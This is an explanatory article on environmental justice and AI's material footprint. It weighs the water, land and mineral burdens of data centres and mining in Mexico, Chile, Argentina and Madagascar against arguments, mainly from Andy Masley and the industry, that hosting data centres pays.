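# Environmental justice and the material footprint of AI: who bears the costs in water, land and minerals

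## What AI takes from the ground, and what environmental justice means

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers in large buildings called data centres. These buildings need electricity, land and usually water, and the computers contain metals that have been mined and refined. Environmental justice is fairness in who bears environmental harm, who decides about it and whose claims others recognise. It applies to AI because people who live beside a mine, a reservoir or a data centre are often not the ones who use the AI or earn money from it. Critics call this unjust, while others think the burdens are small, ordinary for an industry, or well compensated.

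### From the mine to the scrap heap

AI's supply chain starts with mining. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's water institute, lists lithium, cobalt and rare earths among the minerals used in AI hardware, along with copper for servers, buildings and power lines. A single server contains many metals, some only in trace amounts. Mining them takes energy, water and land, and often happens in countries with weak environmental protection.

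Refineries then turn ore into usable metal, sometimes far from the mine. Producers recover gallium, which is used in some of the semiconductors in data-centre hardware, mainly as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. A community affected by gallium production is therefore likely to live near an aluminium works.

Chip factories etch circuits onto thin discs of silicon and rinse the discs with very pure water between steps. The most important chips for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Manufacturers mount them on boards with memory and power supplies to make servers, and data-centre operators stack the servers in racks. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one advanced rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power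 at its peak as 65 households. It would have to shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce.

Servers use about 60 per cent of a data centre's electricity, and the equipment that controls temperature and humidity uses 7 to 30 per cent, depending on its efficiency, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Companies use the servers to train AI models and then to run them for users. Running the models accounts for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy use, so a host community should expect a steady load for years. Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States.

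The power plant may be in another district, and it has its own effects on water and land. Many plants boil water for steam and need more water to cool it. Dams flood valleys, and the mines and plantations that supply fuel take up land. A change that cuts carbon emissions can increase the use of water and land. Aczel and colleagues calculate that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72 per cent on average but multiplies the water footprint by more than thirty and the land footprint by a hundred. Brazil, which gets most of its electricity from dams, emits 77 per cent less carbon per unit of electricity than the world average, but its water and land footprints are nearly three times the average.

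Finally, the hardware wears out or falls behind newer models. AI equipment could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. Where recycling is poor, lead, cadmium and mercury from old electronics get into soil and water. The people most exposed are often those who take the machines apart by hand in poorer countries.

### How a data centre uses water

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In evaporative cooling, a loop of water carries that heat to a cooling tower, where the warm water trickles down while fans draw air past it. A small part of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water runs back to collect more heat. One litre absorbs roughly 0.7 kilowatt-hours as it evaporates. A site that removed all its servers' heat this way would therefore lose about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour the servers used, plus a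 little more for the heat of the cooling machinery.

The operator cannot circulate the same water indefinitely. Evaporation leaves salts behind in the tower, so the operator must periodically drain some of the salty water and add fresh water. Water withdrawal is all the water that a site takes from a source. Water consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. If the drained water returns to the river through a treatment works, it counts as withdrawal but not as consumption. A large withdrawal can still strain a river or an aquifer (a layer of rock or sediment that holds groundwater), because the water may return later or somewhere else.

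Dry cooling works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air across closed coils of coolant, so the site loses almost no water. But air removes heat less well than evaporation does, and the coils can never get cooler than the air around them. The fans have to work harder, and in hot weather the operator may need compressors like those in a refrigerator. Down To Earth reports an estimate from the research firm Rystad Energy that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing and needs an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Dry cooling works best in cold places, and it is easier to use with newer servers cooled by liquid piped to the racks, because they leave less heat for the building's own cooling system.

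The extra electricity matters because generating it usually takes water too. A data centre's direct water use is the water used on site, and its indirect use is the water used to generate its electricity. (Some writers also count water used to manufacture materials as indirect use, as the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025) does.) In the United States, on Rystad's estimates, indirect consumption can be more than twice direct consumption. Whether dry cooling saves water overall therefore depends on the grid. On the figures above, the break-even point is somewhere between 2.9 and 7.2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour generated. But different people bear the two losses, so a town with a shrinking aquifer gains from dry cooling even if a distant reservoir loses more water than the town saves.

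Operators report their direct use as water usage effectiveness (WUE): the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Take a data centre whose servers draw 100 megawatts around the clock. In one day they use:

100 megawatts × 24 hours = 2,400 megawatt-hours = 2.4 million kilowatt-hours

At a WUE of 0, the site evaporates no water. At 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, it evaporates 2.4 million litres a day, nearly enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool, and at 2 litres it evaporates 4.8 million.

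Reported figures span this range and go beyond it. Amazon's cloud business reported a 2025 average of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, with regional figures from 0.02 in Stockholm to 2.85 in Jakarta. For the 100-megawatt example, those regional rates equal 48,000 and 6.8 million litres a day. Microsoft reported 0.27 and Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, 0.91. The companies' figures aren't directly comparable because they treat leased buildings differently, and Amazon and Meta count water withdrawn instead of water consumed, the usual measure for evaporation. Yearly averages also don't show the peak in a site's water demand on the hottest days.

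### The global totals

Aczel and colleagues estimate that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours (448 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, a little less than France. They project 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, with a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres and a land footprint of about 14,500 square kilometres, twice the size of the Jakarta metropolitan area. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is higher, at 485 terawatt-hours, but its 2030 projection is almost the same, at 950.

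The water and land figures are footprints of electricity. The researchers multiplied the electricity by a world average for the water and land that each kilowatt-hour requires. The 14,500 square kilometres are land for power plants, reservoirs and fuel, not the area that data-centre buildings cover. The water total does not include what evaporates from the cooling towers at the data centres.

The totals also cover much more than AI. Data centres host video streaming, online shops, email and company records, and AI took only about 20 per cent of their electricity in 2025. If that share reaches 40 per cent by 2030, as some forecasters expect, AI's part would be 378 terawatt-hours of electricity, 3.7 trillion litres of water and some 5,700 square kilometres of land. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the report, attributed the water use of all data centres to AI when it announced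 that by 2030 "AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people". On the report's numbers, a 40 per cent share would cover the needs of a little over 500 million people, at a bare minimum of about 20 litres a day each.

The method itself is a larger source of uncertainty. The totals work out at about 10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the extra electricity needed for dry cooling would consume more water on an average grid than the cooling saved. The engineering firm Arup cites an IEA estimate of 560 billion litres a year for data centres, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030, which is roughly an eighth of the UN University's figures. Much of the gap probably comes from hydropower and bioenergy, to which Aczel and colleagues assign very large water footprints. Analysts disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to electricity when the reservoir also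 irrigates fields and controls floods. For cooling at the data centres alone, Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst* gives 222 billion litres in 2025 and 644 billion in 2030, or 388 billion if operators pursue water savings aggressively.

These totals don't show whether a particular town's wells are at risk, because water scarcity varies from place to place. Taking a trillion litres spread across wet river basins may do less damage than taking a few million litres a day from a dry one.

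### Where environmental justice comes from

The idea of environmental justice took shape in the United States, in disputes over toxic waste. In the summer of 1978, a transformer company paid a trucking firm to dump liquid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 240 miles of North Carolina roads at night. According to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of North Carolina, the state needed somewhere to put the contaminated soil and bought land from a farmer in financial distress in Warren County, where land was cheap and neighbours were few. The county was also one of the poorest in the state and had the state's highest proportion of Black residents. Most people there drank from wells, and the water table was only about ten feet below the surface.

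In September 1982 police arrested around 500 people who were trying to stop the trucks. The landfill went ahead (the state detoxified it years later), but the protest drew national attention, and many histories date the environmental justice movement from it. *Warren County and the Birth of Environmental Justice* describes a disagreement about this. Robert Bullard treats the protest as the movement's birth, while Dorceta Taylor argues that people applied the term to it only in retrospect.

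The Commission for Racial Justice of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, had joined the protest, and it then investigated whether Warren County was typical. Its report, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), compared communities with and without commercial hazardous-waste facilities. Minorities made up an average of 12 per cent of residents in communities with no facility, 24 per cent in those with one, and 38 per cent in those with two or more, or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or house prices did, even after the researchers controlled for region and urbanisation.

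This was strong evidence of unequal exposure but weaker evidence of its cause, because data on who lives near a facility do not show who lived there when the operator chose the site. The study also found that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with abandoned or closed toxic sites, but so did more than half of all Americans. The commission's argument about jobs has stayed relevant longer than its statistics. It argued that poor communities' need for jobs makes them vulnerable to anyone who presents a hazardous facility as economic development, so it was uneasy about proposals to soften local opposition with economic incentives.

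In October 1991 the commission sponsored a summit in Washington, where some 1,100 people adopted the 17 points of the United Church of Christ's *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). The delegates' demands went well beyond the siting of waste dumps to include protection from toxic materials at every stage, including extraction and production, as well as compensation for victims and respect for the treaties and sovereignty of Native peoples. They also claimed a right to take part "as equal partners at every level of decision-making", from assessing whether a project is needed to enforcement and evaluation.

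### Three parts of justice

In the early 2000s, academic theorists mostly treated environmental justice as a question of who gets the pollution and who gets the benefits. *Reconceiving Environmental Justice* (Schlosberg, 2004) argued that this was too narrow, because the movements themselves were asking for three things: a fair distribution of environmental risk, recognition of the diverse people and experiences in affected communities, and participation in making environmental policy.

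Distributive justice means fair shares of burdens and benefits. For a data centre, it concerns whose water supply becomes scarcer, who breathes the power plant's exhaust and who receives the tax revenue. Procedural justice, which Schlosberg calls participation, means a fair say in decisions, so it matters whether residents hear about a project while they can still change it. Recognition justice means respect for a group's standing and way of life. Officials deny people this respect when they treat a valley as empty because those who graze animals there hold no title to the land.

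Schlosberg, a political theorist, draws here on the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser, who asked why some groups keep ending up with the worse share. Their explanation starts with a lack of respect. Officials who look down on a group do not invite its members to take part in decisions or take them seriously when they do, and people with no say are the most likely to get the landfill. Compensating them afterwards leaves the disrespect and exclusion in place for the next project. Schlosberg's later book *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007) adds a further element, capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be.

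Some theorists do not treat recognition as a separate part of justice. The liberal theorist John Rawls built equal respect into the starting point of his theory, and David Miller argues that a fair procedure already includes it. Schlosberg replies that real communities often have to fight for the equal respect that a theorist may assume. He adds that a state cannot hand out respect like housing, because respect is a relationship between people and depends on culture as well as law.

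Miller has a point, because a hearing is hardly fair if nobody takes the speakers seriously. The separate category is most useful when the hearing and the payment both look fair. A mining company might consult everyone in a district, win a majority vote and pay generously, then dig up the burial ground of a small Indigenous minority. An assessor who checks only the payments and the vote would find nothing wrong.

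## The view that AI repeats an old pattern of extraction

Many critics see the conflicts over data centres and the mines that supply AI as new cases of extractivism, an economic pattern in which a region exports raw resources, suffers the damage and receives little of the value. Latin American writers developed the idea to describe what had happened to their continent since colonial times. On this view, AI companies profit from a pattern older than they are, and their growth makes it worse.

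Four works make the case in detail: Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), Ana Valdivia's *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2024), Sebastián Lehuedé's *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence* (2024) and Paola Tubaro's *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025). None of the four scholars numbers the steps, but their shared argument comes to this:

1. AI's inputs come largely from regions with little economic or political power.
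2. The damage from supplying them stays in those regions.
3. Companies elsewhere capture most of the value.
4. Inherited power, and not free choice, explains why the regions accept these terms.
5. Therefore the arrangement is unjust.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a region had sold its ore freely at a good price, and the buyer had paid for the damage, the region would have little to complain about, even if a chip designer elsewhere made far more money from the metal.

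### The damage stays behind

Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, argues that mining has only ever been profitable because mine owners do not pay for the damage it does, such as poisoned streams, sick miners and displaced communities. Crawford supports this with a line from Georgius Agricola, a sixteenth-century writer on mining, saying that mining does more harm than its metals are worth. But Agricola was reporting the view of mining's opponents, which he went on to reject. Crawford's claim is too sweeping, and it is easier to defend a narrower one, that metal is often cheap because people near the mine bear part of the cost.

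Rare-earth refining at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of this pattern. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but refiners need large volumes of acid to make them usable. An artificial lake beside the city holds more than 180 million tons of processing waste. Crawford, following the writer Tim Maughan, attributes China's dominance of the rare-earth market less to its geology than to its willingness to accept this kind of environmental damage.

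Long supply chains make the damage hard to trace. Off the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, unlicensed miners dive for tin ore on the seabed. They sell it to middlemen, who mix it with ore from authorised mines before selling it on. After that, nobody can tell the two apart. The chipmaker Intel needed more than four years to get a basic picture of its own supply chain. Critics have faulted Intel and Apple for auditing the smelters but not the mines.

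The argument also draws on conflicts over water. Valdivia, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, did fieldwork in the Mexican state of Querétaro, which had ten data centres in 2023 and plans for eighteen more. That October, people from the Indigenous community of Maconí walked for five days to the state capital to demand water. In 2006 the local government had proposed taking water from the community's springs for industrial parks. The community agreed in return for a promise of better infrastructure and drinking water. The government then built a 123-kilometre pipeline, which carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the city and its industry. Valdivia reports that the government broke its promise, the springs are drying up and people walk for hours to fetch water.

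Maconí has a strong complaint against the government, but AI's part in it is unknown. The agreement is older than the data-centre boom, car and aerospace factories came to Querétaro before the data centres did, and the region was in drought. Valdivia could not find out how much water the data centres use, and acknowledges that some of them have nothing to do with AI.

Lehuedé, who works on digital technology at King's College London, studied two conflicts in Chile. One is in the Atacama Desert, where companies extract lithium by pumping up brine and letting it evaporate. The brine isn't drinkable, but the local ecosystem depends on it, and flamingos and algarrobo trees have declined. A council of eighteen Indigenous Lickan Antay communities opposes the pumping. A member of the council's research team spoke of a "slow death" and told Lehuedé that the aquifers might take a century or more to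 recover.

The Lickan Antay also regard water as sacred. Whole towns spend two or three days cleaning the channels that bring it down from the mountains, in a ritual that maintains their bond with their ancestors and the land. Some elders object to measuring the water even to hold the companies to account, because they think measuring treats water as something to manage. Lehuedé draws an "elemental ethics" from this, which judges a technology partly by whether it disrupts people's relations with water, land and air. This is a claim about recognition, and a company could not settle it by paying for the lost water.

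The other conflict was in Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, where Google planned a data centre. Residents learned from the company's environmental report that the site would use 169 litres of water a second. Their poster warned that Google would use as much water in a day as the district uses in a year. Lehuedé repeats this comparison, which is wrong by a factor of several hundred. The site would use 14.6 million litres a day, or about 180 litres for each of the district's 80,000 residents, which is roughly what a person in a city uses at home each day.

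Doubling water demand in a dry district would still have been serious. In a non-binding local vote, 49 per cent rejected the project and 38 per cent approved it. Google later committed to cooling the servers without water, and by December 2023 it had not started building. Cerrillos is evidence that a data centre can threaten a poor district's water, but also that residents can successfully oppose it.

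### Argentina and Madagascar

Tubaro, an economic sociologist at the French national research centre CNRS, looks at countries that supply AI with both minerals and cheap labour. The labour is data work, in which people record their voices, label recordings or check a model's output so that developers can train AI and keep it running. Tubaro calls the combined burden of supplying both a "dual footprint". A material footprint is normally the total mass of raw materials used to make and run a product or service. Official statistics do not separate AI from other industries well enough to calculate one, so Tubaro instead describes who bears which burdens.

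In the first case, Argentina, which holds about a fifth of the world's lithium resources, is the second-largest exporter of lithium to the United States. Economic instability has deterred investment in processing plants, so the country mostly sells raw material and suffers when the price falls, as it did after a peak in 2022. A United Nations commission counted 28 social conflicts over mining in Argentina that year, more than in Brazil but fewer than in Chile or Mexico.

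Many of Argentina's data workers are young men with degrees and regular jobs. They do extra tasks for American platforms because the platforms pay in dollars, which hold their value better than pesos. The pay is low and comes with no social protection, so the workers depend on their Argentine employers for benefits and security. Tubaro calls the platforms free-riders because the Argentine economy covers part of the cost of the labour that American companies buy. Some workers also change their dollars on informal markets, which may reduce the state's tax revenue. Tubaro also identifies benefits, including new mining infrastructure and access to dollars.

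In the second case, Madagascar supplies Japan and South Korea with minerals and France with data work. A Japanese and a South Korean company jointly mine nickel and cobalt at Ambatovy, the largest foreign investment in Madagascar's history. In 2023, Japan and South Korea took about two thirds of the country's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. The mining industry creates few jobs and has few links to other local businesses. In 2021, it produced 32 per cent of exports but only about 1 per cent of government revenue. Campaigners have documented harm to people living near Ambatovy. Almost half of the population does not know how large the country's mineral wealth is.

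Madagascar's data workers have no second job to rely on. Most work in the offices of small local companies that serve French technology firms. Nine in ten are under 35 and three quarters have a degree, but the pay is so low that many live with their parents, who in effect subsidise the French clients. Promotion is rare because the clients keep control of the work or give middle-management jobs to contractors in North Africa.

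Tubaro describes the study as "primarily conceptual". It contains no new data and relies on published research, government websites and trade statistics, although years of fieldwork shaped its outlook. The study's two countries were chosen because they export both minerals and data work, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. The evidence of a link to AI is weaker for minerals than for data work, which is by definition done for AI, because Tubaro does not trace any of the lithium, nickel or cobalt into AI hardware.

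### Ecologically unequal exchange

The premise that the value ends up elsewhere rests on an economic theory whose central idea is to measure trade in physical units as well as in money. The theory builds on world-systems analysis, which divides the world economy into a rich core and a periphery that supplies it.

Suppose a country sells 10,000 tonnes of ore concentrate for $20 million and spends the money on 100 tonnes of servers. The trade balances in dollars, but the country has given up a hundred times the weight it received. It also keeps the waste rock, dirty water and damaged land, which the price did not cover. Theorists call this ecologically unequal exchange.

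They add that the imbalance reinforces itself. The buyer turns the materials into machines that make its workers more productive, so it can buy more materials. The seller is left with a smaller deposit and still needs foreign currency, so it digs faster. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, applies the idea to digital technology, where developing countries export raw minerals and import more valuable manufactured goods. Bonnet, an economist at Paris Nanterre, applies it to the minerals in low-carbon technologies and argues that the heavy social and environmental harm falls on mining countries on the periphery.

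Valdivia also uses the anthropologist Anna Tsing's idea of "supply chain capitalism" to explain how a company can profit from a mine it does not own. Tsing's term describes supply chains in which firms are legally independent but still subject to the discipline of the chain as a whole. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has a Taiwanese company, TSMC, make most of them. Nvidia has reported that its gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten come from 259 companies on six continents. These suppliers compete with one another, and legal responsibility for a polluted river or a low wage stays with the supplier that caused it.

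A gap in tonnes is not an injustice in itself, though. Ore is cheap by weight partly because most of the work comes later. Trade can also leave both sides better off. Australia mines more lithium than any other country and sells most of it abroad as concentrate, yet few people would call Australia exploited. The exchange could be unfair if it causes damage that nobody pays for, or if the seller is too weak to refuse bad terms. Physical accounts can help researchers find such cases, but they can't prove unfairness on their own.

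### Mineral diplomacy and local data-centre fights

The US government also links minerals to AI. Its Pax Silica declaration, the founding text of an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, states that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home* (Lipstein and Kneese, 2026) argues that American pressure on Greenland and Venezuela over natural resources is part of the "same fight" as disputes over data centres in American towns. Lipstein and Kneese are both connected with the research institute Data & Society.

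They argue that one supply chain connects the two, driven by the same alliance of corporate and state power. They also see the damage reaching the United States as its government tries to rely less on foreign minerals. In October 2025 the government bought a stake in the company developing a large lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada, which Indigenous groups and other residents have resisted for years. It has since launched Project Vault, a $12 billion mineral stockpile.

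Lipstein and Kneese argue that campaigners at both ends of the supply chain could achieve more by coordinating. A data-centre developer who meets opposition can move to the next town, but a mining company has to dig where the ore is, so it can't escape protest as easily.

This is good tactical advice, but the case for a single conflict is weaker. Lipstein and Kneese themselves report that the first phase at Thacker Pass should supply lithium for 800,000 electric vehicles and that the stockpile is meant to reduce dependence on China, so the US government would have reasons to want both even without AI. The communities' interests can also conflict, since blocking a mine in Nevada may lead to more pumping in Chile. Lipstein and Kneese recognise this danger and reject "endlessly rearranging environmental sacrifice zones around the globe". They do not oppose all mining, but want minerals used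 to replace fossil fuels and see data centres as competitors for the same batteries. They call that competition zero-sum, which is true only while battery production cannot grow.

### Is the argument about AI or about mining?

The minerals used for AI also go into phones, wind turbines, electric cars and weapons, as Fortune (2026) points out in an article on the polluted water and poor health of many mining communities. *Energy-defence-AI convergence spurs demand for critical minerals*, from the London-based environment and development institute IIED, treats AI as one of three sources of demand that reinforce each other. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in the case studies and still argue that they are about mining in general rather than AI.

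The critics' argument is hardest to make for lithium. Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada and calls it a place "where the stuff of AI is made", and Lehuedé and Tubaro each base a case study on lithium. But Valdivia notes that lithium is not a key element in AI's infrastructure. By Crawford's own figures, one Tesla Model S battery uses as much lithium as about 7,000 smartphones. Lehuedé acknowledges that electric vehicles drive most of the demand, and that AI was not a central term for the activists he met.

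The conflict in the Atacama illustrates the footprint of batteries more than that of AI. The argument for linking it to AI is that data centres need backup batteries (Google says it has installed 100 million cells) and that phones collect the data and deliver the services, but people would own phones without AI. The metals in the chips themselves, such as copper, tantalum and tungsten, would make better examples.

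Valdivia replies that AI's supply chain extends beyond the electronics chain to data centres, data-labelling firms and the big technology companies. Tubaro argues that minerals are the main issue for electronics and energy is the main issue for digital technology in general, while AI needs large amounts of minerals, energy and water together. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, add that a few companies dominate AI and that its demand for computing is growing much faster than that of the information technology sector as a whole.

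The point about growth is the most important of these. A tin diver on Bangka is no better or worse off if the solder goes into an AI server instead of a television, but he is affected if AI increases demand for tin. None of the four works measures how much AI adds to that demand.

The makers of AI can bear some responsibility even if AI is not a special case. A company that buys cheap metal from a poisoned valley benefits from the poisoning, even if others buy there too. But its share of the purchases affects how much it owes and how much would change if it stopped buying.

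### What the word "colonial" adds

Some writers go further and call the pattern colonial. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict*, a paper from the Balsillie School in Canada, describes AI's demand for minerals as "reproducing colonial logics of exploitation". This is a historical claim, and it needs evidence that today's terms of trade descend from past conquest. *Digital Colonialism, Ecological Crisis and the Limits of Techno-Primitivism* holds that the extraction behind digital infrastructure can "mirror and intensify classical colonial logics". Mirroring is only a comparison, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Critical Minerals Workshop Summary Report* makes one without the word "colonial", saying that access to AI's resources "reflects longstanding patterns in extractive sectors".

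Some historical evidence supports the view that AI repeats an old pattern of extraction. In the nineteenth century, engineers insulated undersea telegraph cables with gutta-percha, the latex of a Southeast Asian tree, and Crawford describes how the cable companies' demand stripped the forests of Malaysia and Singapore. Local workers felled the trees for low pay, and traders in Singapore sold the latex to Britain. The British banned the harvest in 1883, when the tree had nearly disappeared. The cables helped Britain control its colonies, and today's undersea cables still follow many of the old imperial routes. Data work in Madagascar also follows colonial ties, since the clients are in France, which once ruled the island and shares its language and legal traditions.

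The mineral trade fits the colonial pattern less well. Madagascar's nickel goes to Japan and South Korea, and South Korea was itself a Japanese colony until 1945. The United States never ruled Argentina. China is one of the two leading AI powers, and the people living beside the waste lake at Baotou are Chinese citizens. In cases like Baotou and Nevada, the divide is between a country's rich cities and its remote districts rather than between an empire and its colonies.

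In Tubaro's account, today's buyer does not have to be the old empire, because a country inherits its role in the world economy. A country that has long exported raw materials, and is short of capital and stable money, will go on exporting them to whoever leads the next industry. This version of the premise about inherited power is more plausible but harder to prove. Argentina and Madagascar chose the rules that favour foreign mining companies, so the critic has to show that their governments had no better option. Tubaro's cases make that believable for Madagascar, one of the poorest countries in the world, but less so for Argentina. She acknowledges that case studies are not well suited to testing causes.

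Critics who hold this view are wary of its vocabulary. Crawford cites other scholars' warning that the term "data colonialism" can hide the real and continuing harms of colonialism. Tubaro thinks "extraction" is too general a metaphor to measure anything with, and offers the footprint as a way to tie it to particular places and people.

The word "colonial" matters most where it changes what someone owes, as it may in the Atacama. The Lickan Antay lived there before Chile took control of the territory in 1883, and the Chilean state now decides which companies may pump the lithium-rich brine. If the Lickan Antay have a valid claim to the land, the state has been licensing the use of something it never owned. A higher price for lithium could fix underpayment, but no price agreed between the state and the companies could settle that claim.

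## The view that AI is an ordinary industry and hosting it pays

Other people see data centres as a fairly clean industry that pays a lot of tax. They argue that a data centre, like a car factory, uses water and land that officials need to plan for, but that a town usually loses more than it saves by turning one away. The best-known defender of this view is Andy Masley, an American writer and independent researcher who took up the subject after people at parties told him that using ChatGPT was terrible for the environment. The data-centre industry makes a similar case. Both draw on an older idea from economics, that it is hard to see who is wronged by a deal that both sides agree to and gain from.

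### A small share of the nation's water

Masley starts with national totals. (American sources count water in gallons of about 3.8 litres.) His reasoning goes like this:

1. The United States consumes about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day.
2. In 2023 all its data centres together consumed 200 to 250 million gallons a day, including the water that power plants lost in supplying them. That is about 0.2 per cent of the national total.
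3. The data centres themselves consumed only 50 million gallons of this, or 0.04 per cent.
4. AI takes about a fifth of data centres' electricity, so he assumes that it also takes a fifth of their water. That makes AI's share 0.04 per cent in all and 0.008 per cent on site.

On these figures, American data centres consume about 3 per cent as much water on site as American golf courses do. If their electricity use triples by 2030, as some forecasts imply, he expects them to consume 150 million gallons a day on site. That is as much as the water consumed by about 260 square miles of irrigated corn, 1 per cent of the country's irrigated corn area.

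The 0.2 per cent figure is probably too low. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), which is critical of the industry, cites an estimate that generating electricity for data centres consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is 578 million gallons a day, about three times Masley's figure, and would raise the total share to nearly 0.5 per cent. Elsewhere in his essay, Masley quotes a similar rate of water use per kilowatt-hour, but he halves it because he distrusts its assumptions. His 2030 forecast is also cautious. The Water Foundation gives a range equivalent to 164 to 301 million gallons a day on site.

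Half of one per cent is still small. By Masley's count, everything an average American eats, buys and uses takes 422 gallons of water a day, as much as 800,000 chatbot prompts. These numbers are a good answer to people who object to using chatbots, since giving them up will not relieve a drought.

### Tax revenue per gallon

Masley also looks at places where trouble seems likely, such as Maricopa County, Arizona, a desert county that contains Phoenix and is attracting many new data centres. He compares the estimated water use of all Arizona's data centres in 2025, 905 million gallons, with the county's total use of 777 billion gallons a year. Even counting the whole state's data centres against one county, their share is only 0.12 per cent. The county's golf courses use 29 billion gallons, or 3.8 per cent, and he calculates that data centres bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon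 as the golf courses.

Data centres easily bring in more tax per litre of water than golf courses, because grass needs a lot of water and a golf course has little expensive equipment to tax. Masley calculates that if Arizona gave its golf courses' water to data centres, it would gain $42 billion a year in tax, more than the $28 billion the state collected in 2023. But that would take at least thirty times as many data centres as Arizona has, and they would all need customers and electricity. Masley is still right that a dry place that needs a tax base does better with industries that earn a lot from a little water.

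He adds that anyone who thinks no water-using industry belongs in the desert should also think Phoenix does not belong there. This leaves out the middle position that a desert city should have industry, but only the kinds that need very little water. Data centres could qualify by using dry cooling, which he says desert operators often choose already.

Hosting a data centre may even improve a local water system. A utility's pipes and treatment works cost much the same however much water it sells, so a large new customer spreads the cost over more gallons. Masley cites research that links a 1 per cent increase in output to a 0.16 per cent fall in unit cost. Most American utilities also charge businesses and households at separate rates, which should protect household bills. Microsoft contributed about $31 million to a plant in Quincy, Washington, that lets data centres reuse their cooling water.

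The main example for the view that hosting pays is Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Masley says they occupy 3 per cent of the county's land and provide 38 per cent of its general fund revenue. In a podcast interview, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he says they use about 10 per cent of the county's water and pay about $1.3 billion a year in tax. But Loudoun was already one of the richest counties in the country, so its success is weak evidence of what a poor county could negotiate.

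### The farmland objection

Many rural opponents of data centers worry more about land than water. "We're taking farmland that could be used to grow food," said Karen Dalton, a Republican candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, in a news story reproduced in Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026).

Masley replies that the amount of land is tiny. He estimates that by 2028 American data centres will occupy about 1,400 square miles, including the land around the buildings, which is equal to 0.3 per cent of the country's prime farmland. American farmland shrank by 77 times as much, 108,000 square miles, between 2000 and 2024, and few people noticed because yields kept rising. Corn for ethanol, which the government requires oil refiners to blend into petrol, covers more than thirty times as much land as the data centres will. The government also pays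 landowners to leave another 40,000 square miles idle. He argues that the only choice is whether a particular field is worth more as a farm or as a data centre, since nobody has to choose between food and computers in general.

This is a convincing answer to fears about the food supply. But Dalton had also heard from farmers who were struggling to acquire land, and the size of the ethanol crop doesn't help them. Masley points out that developers may pay ten times what a field is worth for farming. He argues that higher land prices make farmers who own land richer, but accepts that these prices also shut out new buyers. An older farmer can retire on the sale of a field, while a younger one in the same district who hoped to buy it has to look elsewhere.

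His argument also depends on sellers being willing. Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, turned down a share in an offer of more than $15 million and instead sold his development rights for just under $2 million to a trust that will keep the land as farmland. Masley thinks this was a poor use of the land, but Raudabaugh was free to refuse the offer. Landowners in the path of a new power line may not have that choice, because utilities can use eminent domain to take property in return for compensation. Masley calls this problem "real and serious", although he expects the country to need most of the lines anyway for clean energy.

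### The limits of Masley's case

Masley says he is writing about the United States and knows less about other countries. His essay on water leaves out electricity, which he considers a very real problem, and he does not discuss mining. His conclusions therefore do not contradict what Valdivia, Lehuedé and Tubaro found in Mexico, Chile, Argentina and Madagascar.

He also accepts that some data centres have done serious harm in America. In the interview with Bateman and Masley, he says that Elon Musk's data centre added an unacceptable amount of air pollution to poor, already overburdened communities that lacked the political power to resist. The environmental justice movement exists to fight such cases. He treats this one as a failure of local government, and asks critics to judge data centres as they would any other industry, by how often such failures happen.

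### The industry's own case

The companies make much the same argument. *Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet from the Data Center Coalition, their American trade association, puts data centres' water use at 39 billion gallons in 2025. It compares this with 59 billion for the semiconductor industry, 533 billion for food and drink, and 2,500 billion lost through leaking pipes. The coalition also cites Virginia's legislative auditors, who found that 83 per cent of data centres use no more water than a large office building. But that figure counts buildings, and the other 17 per cent could use most of the water. The coalition introduces the 0.2 per cent figure with "research finds" but links to Masley's blog, so this is not independent confirmation.

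The coalition hired the accounting firm PwC to estimate the economic benefits. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026) credits the industry with supporting 5.5 million jobs, $927 billion of economic output and $204 billion of tax revenue in 2024. About a million of those jobs are in the industry itself, which PwC defines broadly, including data-centre services inside other kinds of company. The rest are at suppliers or depend on spending by workers in the industry and at its suppliers. PwC warns that its figures measure activity the industry supports, not activity it newly created.

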